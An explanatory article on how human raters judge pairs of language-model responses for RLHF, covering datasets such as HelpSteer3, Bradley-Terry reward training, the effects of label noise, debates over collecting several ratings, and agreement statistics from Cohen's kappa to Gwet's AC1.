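# Agreement among human raters in preference data for language models

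## How raters compare responses and what their choices train

Preference data record people's choices between responses from a language model. A person reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers use such choices to test models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards responses people would prefer. People often disagree about which response is better, so a developer must decide how many people should judge each pair, how to measure their agreement, and what to record when they split. The right decision depends a good deal on how the choices will be used.

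In what follows, a rater is a person who judges responses (often called an annotator or labeler in papers). A comparison is one prompt with two responses, and a rating is one rater's judgment of a comparison. A label is the value the developer finally records for a comparison, which may be based on one rating or several.

### One comparison from start to finish

Laboratories publish little about how they collect comparisons, though the chip company NVIDIA is a partial exception. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released over 40,000 comparisons and the guidelines their raters followed. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and two different models from a pool of 17 responded to each prompt.

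One example in those guidelines uses the prompt "Who won the Euro 2024", about the football tournament. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. Response 2 gives the right date and city but incorrectly names England.

Some raters favor a response because of its position, so the developer should randomize which model's response comes first. Wang and colleagues checked their finished data for this bias. On a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), the average label was -0.003, so any net bias was tiny.

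The rater first decides whether to skip the task, for instance because it contains personal information or asks for medical advice. The rater then scores each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities: correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Raters may check facts with a search engine but not with a language model. They choose between the responses only after scoring them. For example, if a user mainly wants to know who won a contest, the guidelines favor a response that names the right winner but makes two small errors over one that gets the winner wrong, because two small errors matter less than one large one.

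HelpSteer3 raters choose among six grades: slightly better, better or much better, in either direction. They can also select "neither response is valid", but they cannot declare a tie. If they consider the responses equal, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early Anthropic interface with eight grades and no middle, and the public website Arena, where visitors compare two models and may declare a tie. These differences change the data, because a rater with no opinion can record a tie on Arena but records a slight preference for the shorter response in HelpSteer3.

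Three to five raters judged each HelpSteer3 comparison. Suppose three of them rate the football pair -2, -2 and -1. The average is -1.67, which rounds to -2, so the label is "Response 1 is better". When the average rounded to zero, Wang and colleagues kept the comparison in the public dataset but left it out of training.

Most developers then discard the grade. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on a two-way label, so the training data contains only the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. "Chosen" means better than the other response shown, and both may be wrong. In the example, the chosen response still has the wrong date and the wrong city.

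### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, pA/(pA + pB). If one writes each strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score, and divides top and bottom by exp(rA), the result is

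P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = -log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

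A wrong label swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in this formula. The table gives the loss (with natural logarithms) for a pair in which the reward model already scores A above B.

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that a judge prefers A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

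Suppose A really is better and its score is 2 points higher than B's. A correct label barely changes the scores, because the reward model already gives A an 88 percent chance of being chosen. A wrong label produces a large loss, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the reward model gave to the recorded choice, so it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the wrong one. With this gap in scores, one wrong label cancels the effect of about seven correct ones.

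Scattered labelling mistakes narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses, but they reverse the order only when they outnumber the correct labels. If nine in ten labels on similar comparisons favour response A over response B, the loss is lowest when A scores log 9, or about 2.2, higher than B. If only three in four do, the best gap falls to log 3, or about 1.1. Mistakes that consistently favour the same kind of response do more harm. The developer next trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, so any bias in the labels becomes part of the training target.

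A minority choice isn't always a mistake either. With a gap of 1, the formula implies that 27 percent of choices will go to B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state the underlying assumption that each pair has one fixed probability of A being preferred and that disagreement is noise around it. Two raters with firm, opposite tastes can produce the same data as two raters who each tossed a coin.

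### Labels for training and labels for testing

Developers also use human labels as an answer key to test reward models and language models that act as automatic judges. They count how often the model's choice matches the label, so wrong labels distort the score. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's. A perfect model then scores 90 percent. A model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 86 percent, and one that is right 85 percent of the time scores 78 percent, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to eight. Adding test items makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove this distortion. Better labels reduce it, and collecting more ratings of the same items is one way to get them.

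*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses a dataset, UPHELD, with five independent human ratings for every conversation turn. All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those items, an automatic judge scored 0.93 with a two-way scale and 0.63 with a graded one. Across the dataset, the judge performed better when the human raters agreed more. The paper interprets disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult. That is plausible, but the judge may also have scored lower because the answer key was weak on items where the winning answer had only two of the five votes.

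A test that ranks whole models can, like training, rely on one vote per comparison if there are plenty of comparisons. A site such as Arena adds up votes over many different prompts, and the order of two models depends on the total. If one model deserves to win 60 percent of the time and a random tenth of the votes are wrong, it still wins 58 percent. The right number of raters therefore depends on how the ratings will be used, even for one developer, who may reasonably buy one rating per comparison for a large training set and five per comparison for a small test set.

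### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity are separate properties of a rating. A rating is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same answer, and valid if it measures what the developer wanted to measure.

The simplest agreement statistic is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs who gave the same rating. The best known is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of these statistics, James (2026) concludes that agreement is "a context-dependent indicator of reliability", not an absolute measure of quality. Agreement between raters also doesn't measure whether each rater isself-consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a concern from behavioral science that there may be no stable attitude to measure, because some people form an opinion only when asked. It proposes checking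 whether answers hold up over time and when the question is framed differently.

Raters can agree equally often whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong, so the ratings alone can't show which is the case. If five raters judge independently and each has a 70 percent chance of picking the better response, any two of them agree 58 percent of the time, and the majority is right in about 84 percent of cases. If the worse response is fluent and confidently worded, each rater might instead have a 70 percent chance of picking that one. Two raters would still agree 58 percent of the time, but the majority would be wrong in about 84 percent of cases, and adding raters would make it wrong more often.

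Evidence suggests that raters share errors of this kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) used language models to generate texts of varying assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to judge them. A text's assertiveness skewed how often people perceived factual errors in it. Overall preference scores captured most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The study also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, as one would expect if the reward model learned the bias in the labels.

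Working conditions might also bias raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress or distressing material could shift what raters reward, and that the shift would survive averaging if many raters shifted the same way. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less comes from comparing ordinary responses. Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions, whatever their cause.

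Instructions can also raise agreement without revealing more about what users want. Under the HelpSteer3 rule for ties, two raters who see no difference between a long response and a short one will both choose the short one because the rule tells them to. Their label is valid if the developer wants to measure how well responses meet a written standard, but it may be distorted if the developer wants to know what users would like.

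Checking validity therefore requires information from outside the ratings. For the football question, a search shows who won. The raters' written reasons also help a little. In HelpSteer3, 49 percent of the short justifications contained words related to correctness and 31 percent contained words related to length or detail. For science and mathematics prompts, the share for correctness rose to 62 percent. This suggests that raters paid more attention to facts where facts mattered more, though it doesn't show that they got the facts right.

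### Who the raters are and what they are still needed for

The first general-purpose preference datasets used raters who had undergone little screening. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and Open Assistant (2023) used volunteers. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the low quality of both datasets to limited quality control. NVIDIA's later datasets used contractors recruited and managed by an outside vendor. For the first of these datasets, candidates had to pass a training course and trial assignments.

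For HelpSteer3 the company hired people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, people with software engineering experience for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, though the mix of countries differed sharply by task. Of the raters for general prompts, 57 percent were in the United States and 17 percent in Britain. Of those for code, 25 percent were in the United States, 20 percent in India and 15 percent in Egypt. Specialists should help most with validity, since they can recognise a confident wrong answer that would fool a layperson. They also cost more, which makes a second or third rating harder to justify.

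Ordinary users also act as raters when a chatbot shows them two responses and they choose the one they prefer. They judge responses to their own prompts by their own needs, an advantage hired raters lack, but nobody trains them or checks their work.

Programs and language models now do much of the work that once went to human raters. Where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, developers can train on the result of the check. For other prompts, they often ask a strong language model to choose between the responses. The 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI raters have their own biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which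 was the rater for several popular datasets, tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it.

Human comparisons are still used where no program can check the answer, as with the pace of a story or the tone of a reply, and to test whether AI raters are any good. Selling human preference tests is also a growing business. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling them to companies. For the latest models, the share of preference data that comes from people rather than other models is not public.

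## Four views on collecting several ratings

Developers and researchers disagree about whether to pay several people to judge the same comparison, and about what to do with the ratings. Some collect only one rating per comparison. Some combine several ratings into one label, while others keep every rating. A fourth group would first check whether a rating expresses any preference.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful example for comparing these views. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider and runs to 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference. Suppose five people could rate this pair, and three would choose the short response and two the long one.

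### One rating is enough

The case for single ratings is mostly about money. A developer who can afford 30,000 ratings can buy one for each of 30,000 comparisons or three for each of 10,000. Single ratings cover three times as many comparisons, and scattered mistakes do limited harm as long as correct labels outnumber them.

Two influential early datasets followed this reasoning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 65,000 comparisons to train OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Most comparisons had only one rater, but between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they had differed.

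The team found that the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' own choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single rater. They still usually collected only one rating per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput".

Anthropic's researchers took a similar approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how they collected HH-RLHF. A crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose one to continue with. This design makes it hard to add a second rater, because each choice affects the rest of the conversation. The researchers gathered about 160,000 comparisons. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

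They didn't filter raters by agreement, and later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63 percent of the time. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data, so their habits could have affected the whole dataset.

Single ratings have some theoretical support. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that, on a fixed budget, it is best to label each example once if the raters' quality is above a threshold. Its experiments used image classification, where there is a correct answer. The result also depended on the training method. With a standard algorithm that estimates each rater's reliability, repeated labels could be the better use of the budget because they help identify the reliable raters.

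A similar argument applies to testing. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that, in human evaluation of machine translation, rating each document once gives more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

For the necklace question, a developer who follows this approach asks one of the five people. The label has a 60 percent chance of favouring the short response and a 40 percent chance of favouring the long one, and the record doesn't show that the five disagree. Over many similar comparisons, though, three labels in five would favour the short response, so the gap in scores that best fits those labels would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that sees enough such comparisons can therefore learn the right odds from one label per comparison.

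On this view, a reward model trained on the 30,000 single ratings should beat one trained on the 10,000 comparisons with three ratings each. Discarding doubtful labels should usually make the model worse, because even a doubtful label contains some information. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help their reward model.

### Several ratings, one clean label

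NVIDIA's researchers used one rater per response for their first HelpSteer dataset. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) required at least three, because their early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. They argued that noisy ratings could make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. For both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped items on which even those differed widely.

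The best argument for this approach is that a small dataset can train a good reward model. HelpSteer2 contains only 10,681 pairs of responses, but a reward model trained on it scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The same base model scored 73.9 percent when trained on HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times as large. But the two datasets differ in many other ways. HelpSteer2 has responses from stronger models, and its raters scored each response on five qualities, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from having more raters.

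The NVIDIA teams accept that some disagreement is a matter of taste. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues say a wide split suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. Either way, they have no label they trust, so they leave the comparison out. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to teach a clear standard from clear cases, but it means the reward model trains on fewer contested questions, which users will still ask.

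If all five people rate the necklace pair, the majority label is "short". If only three do, the short response wins in seven of the ten possible groups of three. With only three ratings, the developer might also drop the pair. Suppose the short response is Response 1 and the three raters give -2, -1 and +2 on the HelpSteer3 scale. These ratings are more than two grades apart, so the developer drops the pair. With all five ratings, the developer would always keep it, because the three people who prefer the short response can't be more than two grades apart.

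Majority voting also changes what the reward model learns. If every similar comparison has the label "short", training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores, well beyond the 0.41 that matches a 60 percent preference. That is an improvement if the short response is better and two of the five people were mistaken. If those two wanted more detail, the label overstates how widely people prefer the short response.

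People who hold this view should expect clean labels to produce a better reward model than single raw votes on the same comparisons. To justify the cost, the gain must also be larger than what the developer would get from spending the money on new comparisons.

### Keep every vote

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements in the two datasets they studied reflect individual tastes or unclear prompts, and that relatively few are mistakes. If so, a majority label discards information about users, such as the fact that two in five wanted the longer answer. A reward model trained on majority labels can strongly favour one response even when people are divided, and a language model trained on its scores learns to serve only one group. Similarly, in testing, a judge that always picks a winner may penalize a model for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt.

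Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and Olivier Delalleau worked on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and *Diverging Preferences*, so these views don't belong to rival groups of researchers. *Diverging Preferences* required no new ratings, because the team released the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. Once a developer has paid for individual ratings, keeping them costs almost nothing.

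For the necklace pair, the developer records that three of five people, or 60 percent, chose the short response. If training treats each vote as a separate example, the best score gap is again 0.41. Single votes on many similar comparisons would give the same gap, but five votes on this pair also show that people disagree about it.

Even so, a single score per response can't distinguish an answer that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. Suppose five people rate one response 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3.4. Zhang and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores, which would be wider for the first response than for the second. A developer could then take the disagreement into account, for instance by having the model ask how much detail the user wants.

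This approach depends on disagreement following a pattern that a reward model can learn. Contested comparisons should share features, such as a large difference in length or a vague prompt, that the model can recognize in advance. If disagreement were random, the extra votes would be useful mainly for finding the majority.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, make the related argument that picking a single winner can discard another answer that most people accept. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

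That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses. If each decision had been an independent draw with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The count therefore doesn't show that people had different cultural perspectives, although some of their written reasons suggest they did. But it shows that a losing response may be perfectly acceptable. All five people in the necklace example might be content with either answer.

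### Check for a preference first

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think the debate about combining votes skips an earlier question, which is whether the ratings are preferences. They write that "Measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", so a developer should answer that question before deciding how to combine the ratings. They distinguish four kinds of rating that need different treatment.

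| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The task or the rater's handling of it produced the answer, as when someone misreads a response | Fix the task or screen the raters |
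| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

The main test is whether raters are consistent. A developer can repeat or reword an item, reverse the order of the responses, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on related items. For the necklace pair, the developer would ask the same five people to judge it again after a delay. If all five repeat their choices, the 3 to 2 division is probably real and the 60 percent is worth keeping, but if several switch, the original count meant little.

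A 3 to 2 split alone can't show whether five raters really disagree or are answering at random. If all five tossed a coin, they would split 3 to 2 in one direction or the other 62.5 percent of the time. If they tossed again, all five would repeat their first answers only about 3 percent of the time.

Asking the same rater again has limits too, since the rater may remember the earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that two raters can each be consistent while judging different things, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Detecting this difference requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

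Ghafouri and colleagues concede that checking every rating would be expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset instead. They don't know how much checking is needed to improve the data noticeably. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are most concerned about questions of values, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

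Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle inconsistent raters. They reply that a missing preference and an unstable one need different remedies. They add that inconsistent raters in one dataset tended to judge harm more permissively, a bias that averaging wouldn't cancel. If they are right, even attentive raters should change many of their answers when asked again, and removing the least consistent raters should change a good number of labels.

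### The facts in dispute

OpenAI's own figures suggest that three raters produce a better label than one. Part of the disagreement is about whether that better label improves the reward model more than two new comparisons would. The answer could depend on how much variety the dataset already has and how often raters make the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether review improves labels or mainly makes them look more consistent. In the necklace example, the five people form ten pairs, four of which agree, so raw agreement is 40 percent. If the developer removes the two votes for the long response, agreement rises to 100 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind or checked a fact. A useful test would compare the labels before and after review with an outside standard, or train a reward model on each version.

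Asking the same people to repeat the necklace comparison would help show what their disagreement consists of, because each explanation implies a different rate of matching answers. People with firm tastes should nearly always give the same answer again. If each person has a 70 percent chance of picking the better response each time, 58 percent of answers should match. If people have no preferences, half should match. Telling 58 percent from 50 percent would take well over a hundred repeated ratings, and a real dataset probably contains a mixture of all three cases.

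Finally, if confidence or response time could identify weak labels, developers could save money by collecting one rating for most comparisons and paying for more only where the first rater hesitated. Anthropic left out comparisons on which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, while OpenAI kept low-confidence labels for training. A quick answer is ambiguous, since it may come from a careless rater or an easy comparison. Neither confidence nor speed is likely to reveal a firm difference in taste, because the two people who want the long necklace answer may choose it quickly and confidently.

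## Measuring agreement with kappa and related statistics

Two raters who decide by coin toss would agree on about half of two-way comparisons, so raw agreement of 73 percent is less impressive than it looks. Most papers correct for chance agreement with a statistic from the kappa family. Most of these statistics use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. For some kinds of data, that difference alone can change the result from 0 to nearly 1.

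### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the original version in 1960, for two raters who judge the same items:

kappa = (po - pe)/(1 - pe)

Here po is the raw agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if each rater chose each option at the same overall rate but independently of the other rater. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons, with the two responses in random order.

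| | Rater 2 chose the first response | Rater 2 chose the second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose the first response | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Rater 1 chose the second response | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The raters agree on 37 + 36 = 73 comparisons, so po is 0.73. Rater 1 chose the first response 50 percent of the time and rater 2 chose it 51 percent of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the first response on 0.50 × 0.51 = 25.5 percent of comparisons and the second on 0.50 × 0.49 = 24.5 percent. These sum to a pe of 0.50, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Kappa would also be 0.46 if the raters truly agreed on 46 comparisons and tossed coins for the other 54, matching by chance on 27 of them.

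Showing the two responses in random order keeps chance agreement (pe) close to 0.5, because raters who judge the content have no reason to choose the first response more often than the second. Kappa is then about 2po - 1, where po is the observed agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.26. A ten-point difference in raw agreement changes kappa by about 0.20.

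This shortcut works only if the analyst records choices by position. Suppose each comparison sets a new model against an old one, and both raters prefer the new model 80 percent of the time. An analyst who records "new" or "old" gets a pe of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73 percent agreement now gives a kappa of 0.16. Both values are correct, but recording by position compares the raters with people who never read the responses, while recording by model compares them with people who know only that the new model usually wins. Readers therefore need to know how the analyst recorded the choices to interpret kappa.

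### Ties and other extra options

A tie option usually lowers pe, the agreement expected by chance. If 10 percent of ratings are ties and the rest divide evenly, pe is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415, and 73 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.54. If raters use all three options equally often, pe falls to 0.33, and the same 73 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. But raw agreement would probably fall too, because one rater can declare a tie where another records a slight preference. Kappa may therefore rise or fall, depending on how raters use the option.

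In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026), two raters compared 350 pairs of simple pictures drawn by language models. They could choose either picture, "both valid" or "neither valid". They agreed on 247 pairs, or 70.6 percent, and nearly half of those agreements were on one of the two tie-like options. The paper reports a value of 0.60 for Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa explained below. This implies chance agreement of about 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from four equally popular options. With only two options in random order, the same agreement rate would have given an alpha of about 0.41.

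Some researchers assume that every option is equally likely by chance. With k options, the statistic is then (k × po - 1)/(k - 1). James traces it to a 1954 paper by Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, who called it S. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of economic advice from language models, calls it PABAK, for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", and others call it the Brennan-Prediger coefficient. It is easy to compute, but it can rise when no ratings have changed. If raters agree 73 percent of the time on a choice between two options, adding a tie option that nobody selects raises the statistic from 0.46 to 0.60, while Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.46.

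### Ordered scales

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On the HelpSteer3 scale from -3 to +3, it counts "much better" against "better" as heavily as "much better" against "much worse". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual quadratic weight, which *PrivDev* (2026) sets out for a related statistic, is

weight = 1 - (difference/largest possible difference)²

Identical ratings earn 1 and opposite ends of the scale earn 0. The analyst averages these weights to get po and pe and puts them into the usual formula. With quadratic weights the whole calculation reduces to something simpler:

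weighted kappa = 1 - (average squared difference)/(average squared difference expected by chance)

Here are ten comparisons that two raters graded on the six-grade scale, which has no zero.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | -3 | -2 | -2 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | -2 | -2 | -3 | -1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
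| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences average 0.8. To find the average expected by chance, the analyst pairs each of rater 1's ten ratings with each of rater 2's. The squared differences in those 100 pairs average 7.6, so weighted kappa is 1 - 0.8/7.6 = 0.89.

Other methods give very different values for the same ratings. Unweighted kappa, which counts only identical grades as agreement, is 0.39, with the raters giving identical grades on five of the ten comparisons. Linear weights, which use the difference between grades instead of its square, give 0.73. If the analyst keeps only the direction of each preference, the raters agree on nine of the ten comparisons and kappa is 0.80.

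Quadratic weights penalize reversals heavily. If rater 2 had given -3 instead of +3 on the last comparison, weighted kappa would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.42. Quadratic weights don't always give a higher kappa than linear weights. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a study of legal reasoning (2026), one set of ratings has a kappa of 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones, while another has 0.91 and 0.85.

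Weighted kappa also has the drawback, for preference data, of treating the gap between -3 and -1 the same as the gap between -1 and +1. Both are two points, but the raters disagree on the winner only in the second case. Most developers train only on the winner, so plain kappa on direction, 0.80 in this example, is more relevant to them.

### More than two raters, and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa, published by Joseph Fleiss in 1971, extends the idea to any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of ratings. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs who agree. If n raters judge an item and n1, n2 and so on choose each option, that share is

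[n1(n1 - 1) + n2(n2 - 1) + ...]/[n(n - 1)]

The average over all items is po. To get pe, the analyst pools everyone's ratings, finds each option's share and sums the squares of those shares.

Suppose three raters judge five comparisons, and their votes for the first and second response are 3-0, 3-0, 2-1, 1-2 and 0-3. All pairs of raters agree on the three unanimous comparisons, and one pair in three agrees on each of the other two, so the observed agreement po is 0.733. The first response received 9 of the 15 votes, so the agreement expected by chance, pe, is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is (0.733 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.44.

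Pooling treats the raters as interchangeable, which matters when one is stricter than another. Suppose rater 1 accepts 90 percent of responses and rater 2 accepts 60 percent, all of which rater 1 also accepted. They agree on 70 percent. Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own acceptance rate, is 0.29, while the pooled version is 0.20. The pooled version counts the difference in strictness fully as disagreement, while Cohen's partly adjusts for it. Pooling is the sensible choice for a dataset with thousands of anonymous raters, since a new rater could be anyone.

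Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 - Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered options, a pair of ratings counts 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that with complete data alpha is almost the same as the pooled kappa. They differ only because De in alpha is based on drawing two ratings without replacement, which multiplies the expected disagreement by M/(M - 1), where M is the total number of ratings. In the example above, M is 15, Do is 0.267 and De is 0.514, so alpha is 0.48, compared with a pooled kappa of 0.44. With 3,000 ratings the two would be indistinguishable.

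With two raters and no missing data, Krippendorff's alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled ratings, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own, so the two differ when one rater is stricter. Menzner and Leidner's algebra implies that alpha and Fleiss' kappa are about equally sensitive to lopsided categories, although James lists alpha as only moderately sensitive and Fleiss' kappa as highly sensitive.

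Alpha's main advantage is that it accepts items with different numbers of ratings. If one of the three raters had skipped the last comparison, an analyst using Fleiss' kappa would have to drop that comparison or find another rating. Alpha would use the two remaining ratings and come to 0.42. An item with only one rating is excluded because that rating can't be compared with another. The analyst can also replace the 0-or-1 count with squared differences, which makes alpha very similar to quadratic weighted kappa but usable with any number of raters.

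For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues chose quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa over both alternatives. They reasoned that with about 1,000 raters, the same group of people rarely judged the same items. Quadratic weights suit their ordered scores, but the argument against alpha isn't convincing, because alpha doesn't require the same people to rate every item. With so many raters who seldom overlap, an analyst has to treat each item's raters as interchangeable anyway, and weighted kappa and alpha should then give nearly the same value.

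### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one category is much more common than the others. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different pe. If a share p of all ratings falls in one of two categories,

pe = 2p(1 - p)

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only some of the time. It estimates how often they guess from the spread of the ratings. An even split suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided one suggests very little. With two categories, the estimated rate of guessing is 4p(1 - p), where p is the share of ratings in one category. Two guesses match half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pe, is 2p(1 - p). With q categories, pe is the sum of p(1 - p) over all of them, divided by q - 1. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

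The formula shows that AC1's chance term depends on how often raters use each category, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes it as independent of this. As one category's share of the ratings approaches 100 percent, kappa's pe rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. The table assumes that two raters agree on 90 percent of items. The last column gives the AC1 of two people who ignore the items and choose categories at random, at the same rates as those raters.

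| Share of ratings in the larger category | Pooled kappa | PABAK | AC1 | AC1 of random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 95% | -0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The choice between kappa, alpha and AC1 makes no difference in the top row. Two-way comparisons in random order belong in that row, so the choice hardly matters for the most common kind of preference data. It matters for questions where one answer is much more common than the other, such as whether a response is acceptable, whether to skip a task, or whether neither response is valid.

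The main objection to AC1 is that zero doesn't mean "no better than random answers" when one category is much more common than the others. Menzner and Leidner simulated raters who answered at random and chose one answer 80 percent of the time. The average AC1 was 0.53, while the pooled kappa stayed at about zero. Menzner and Leidner also cite a 2023 paper by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke, who argue that AC1 can't simply replace kappa because it is based on a different model. But Konstantinidis and colleagues found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from one sample to the next, which is useful when a study has few items and few exceptions to the common answer.

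| Statistic | Source of chance agreement | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own habits | Two identifiable raters who judged the same items |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with partial credit | Two raters and an ordered scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | Everyone's habits pooled | Many interchangeable raters, with equal numbers per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled habits, drawn without replacement | Missing ratings, any number of raters, any scale |
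| Gwet's AC1 | An estimate of how often raters guess | Lopsided categories, if raw agreement and kappa appear beside it |

### Near-perfect agreement and a kappa of zero

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when a remembered preference should guide its answer. Each item pairs a situation where the preference applies with one where it doesn't. Two raters checked 200 of these pairs and answered several questions about them.

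| Question | Judgments | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | -0.010 |
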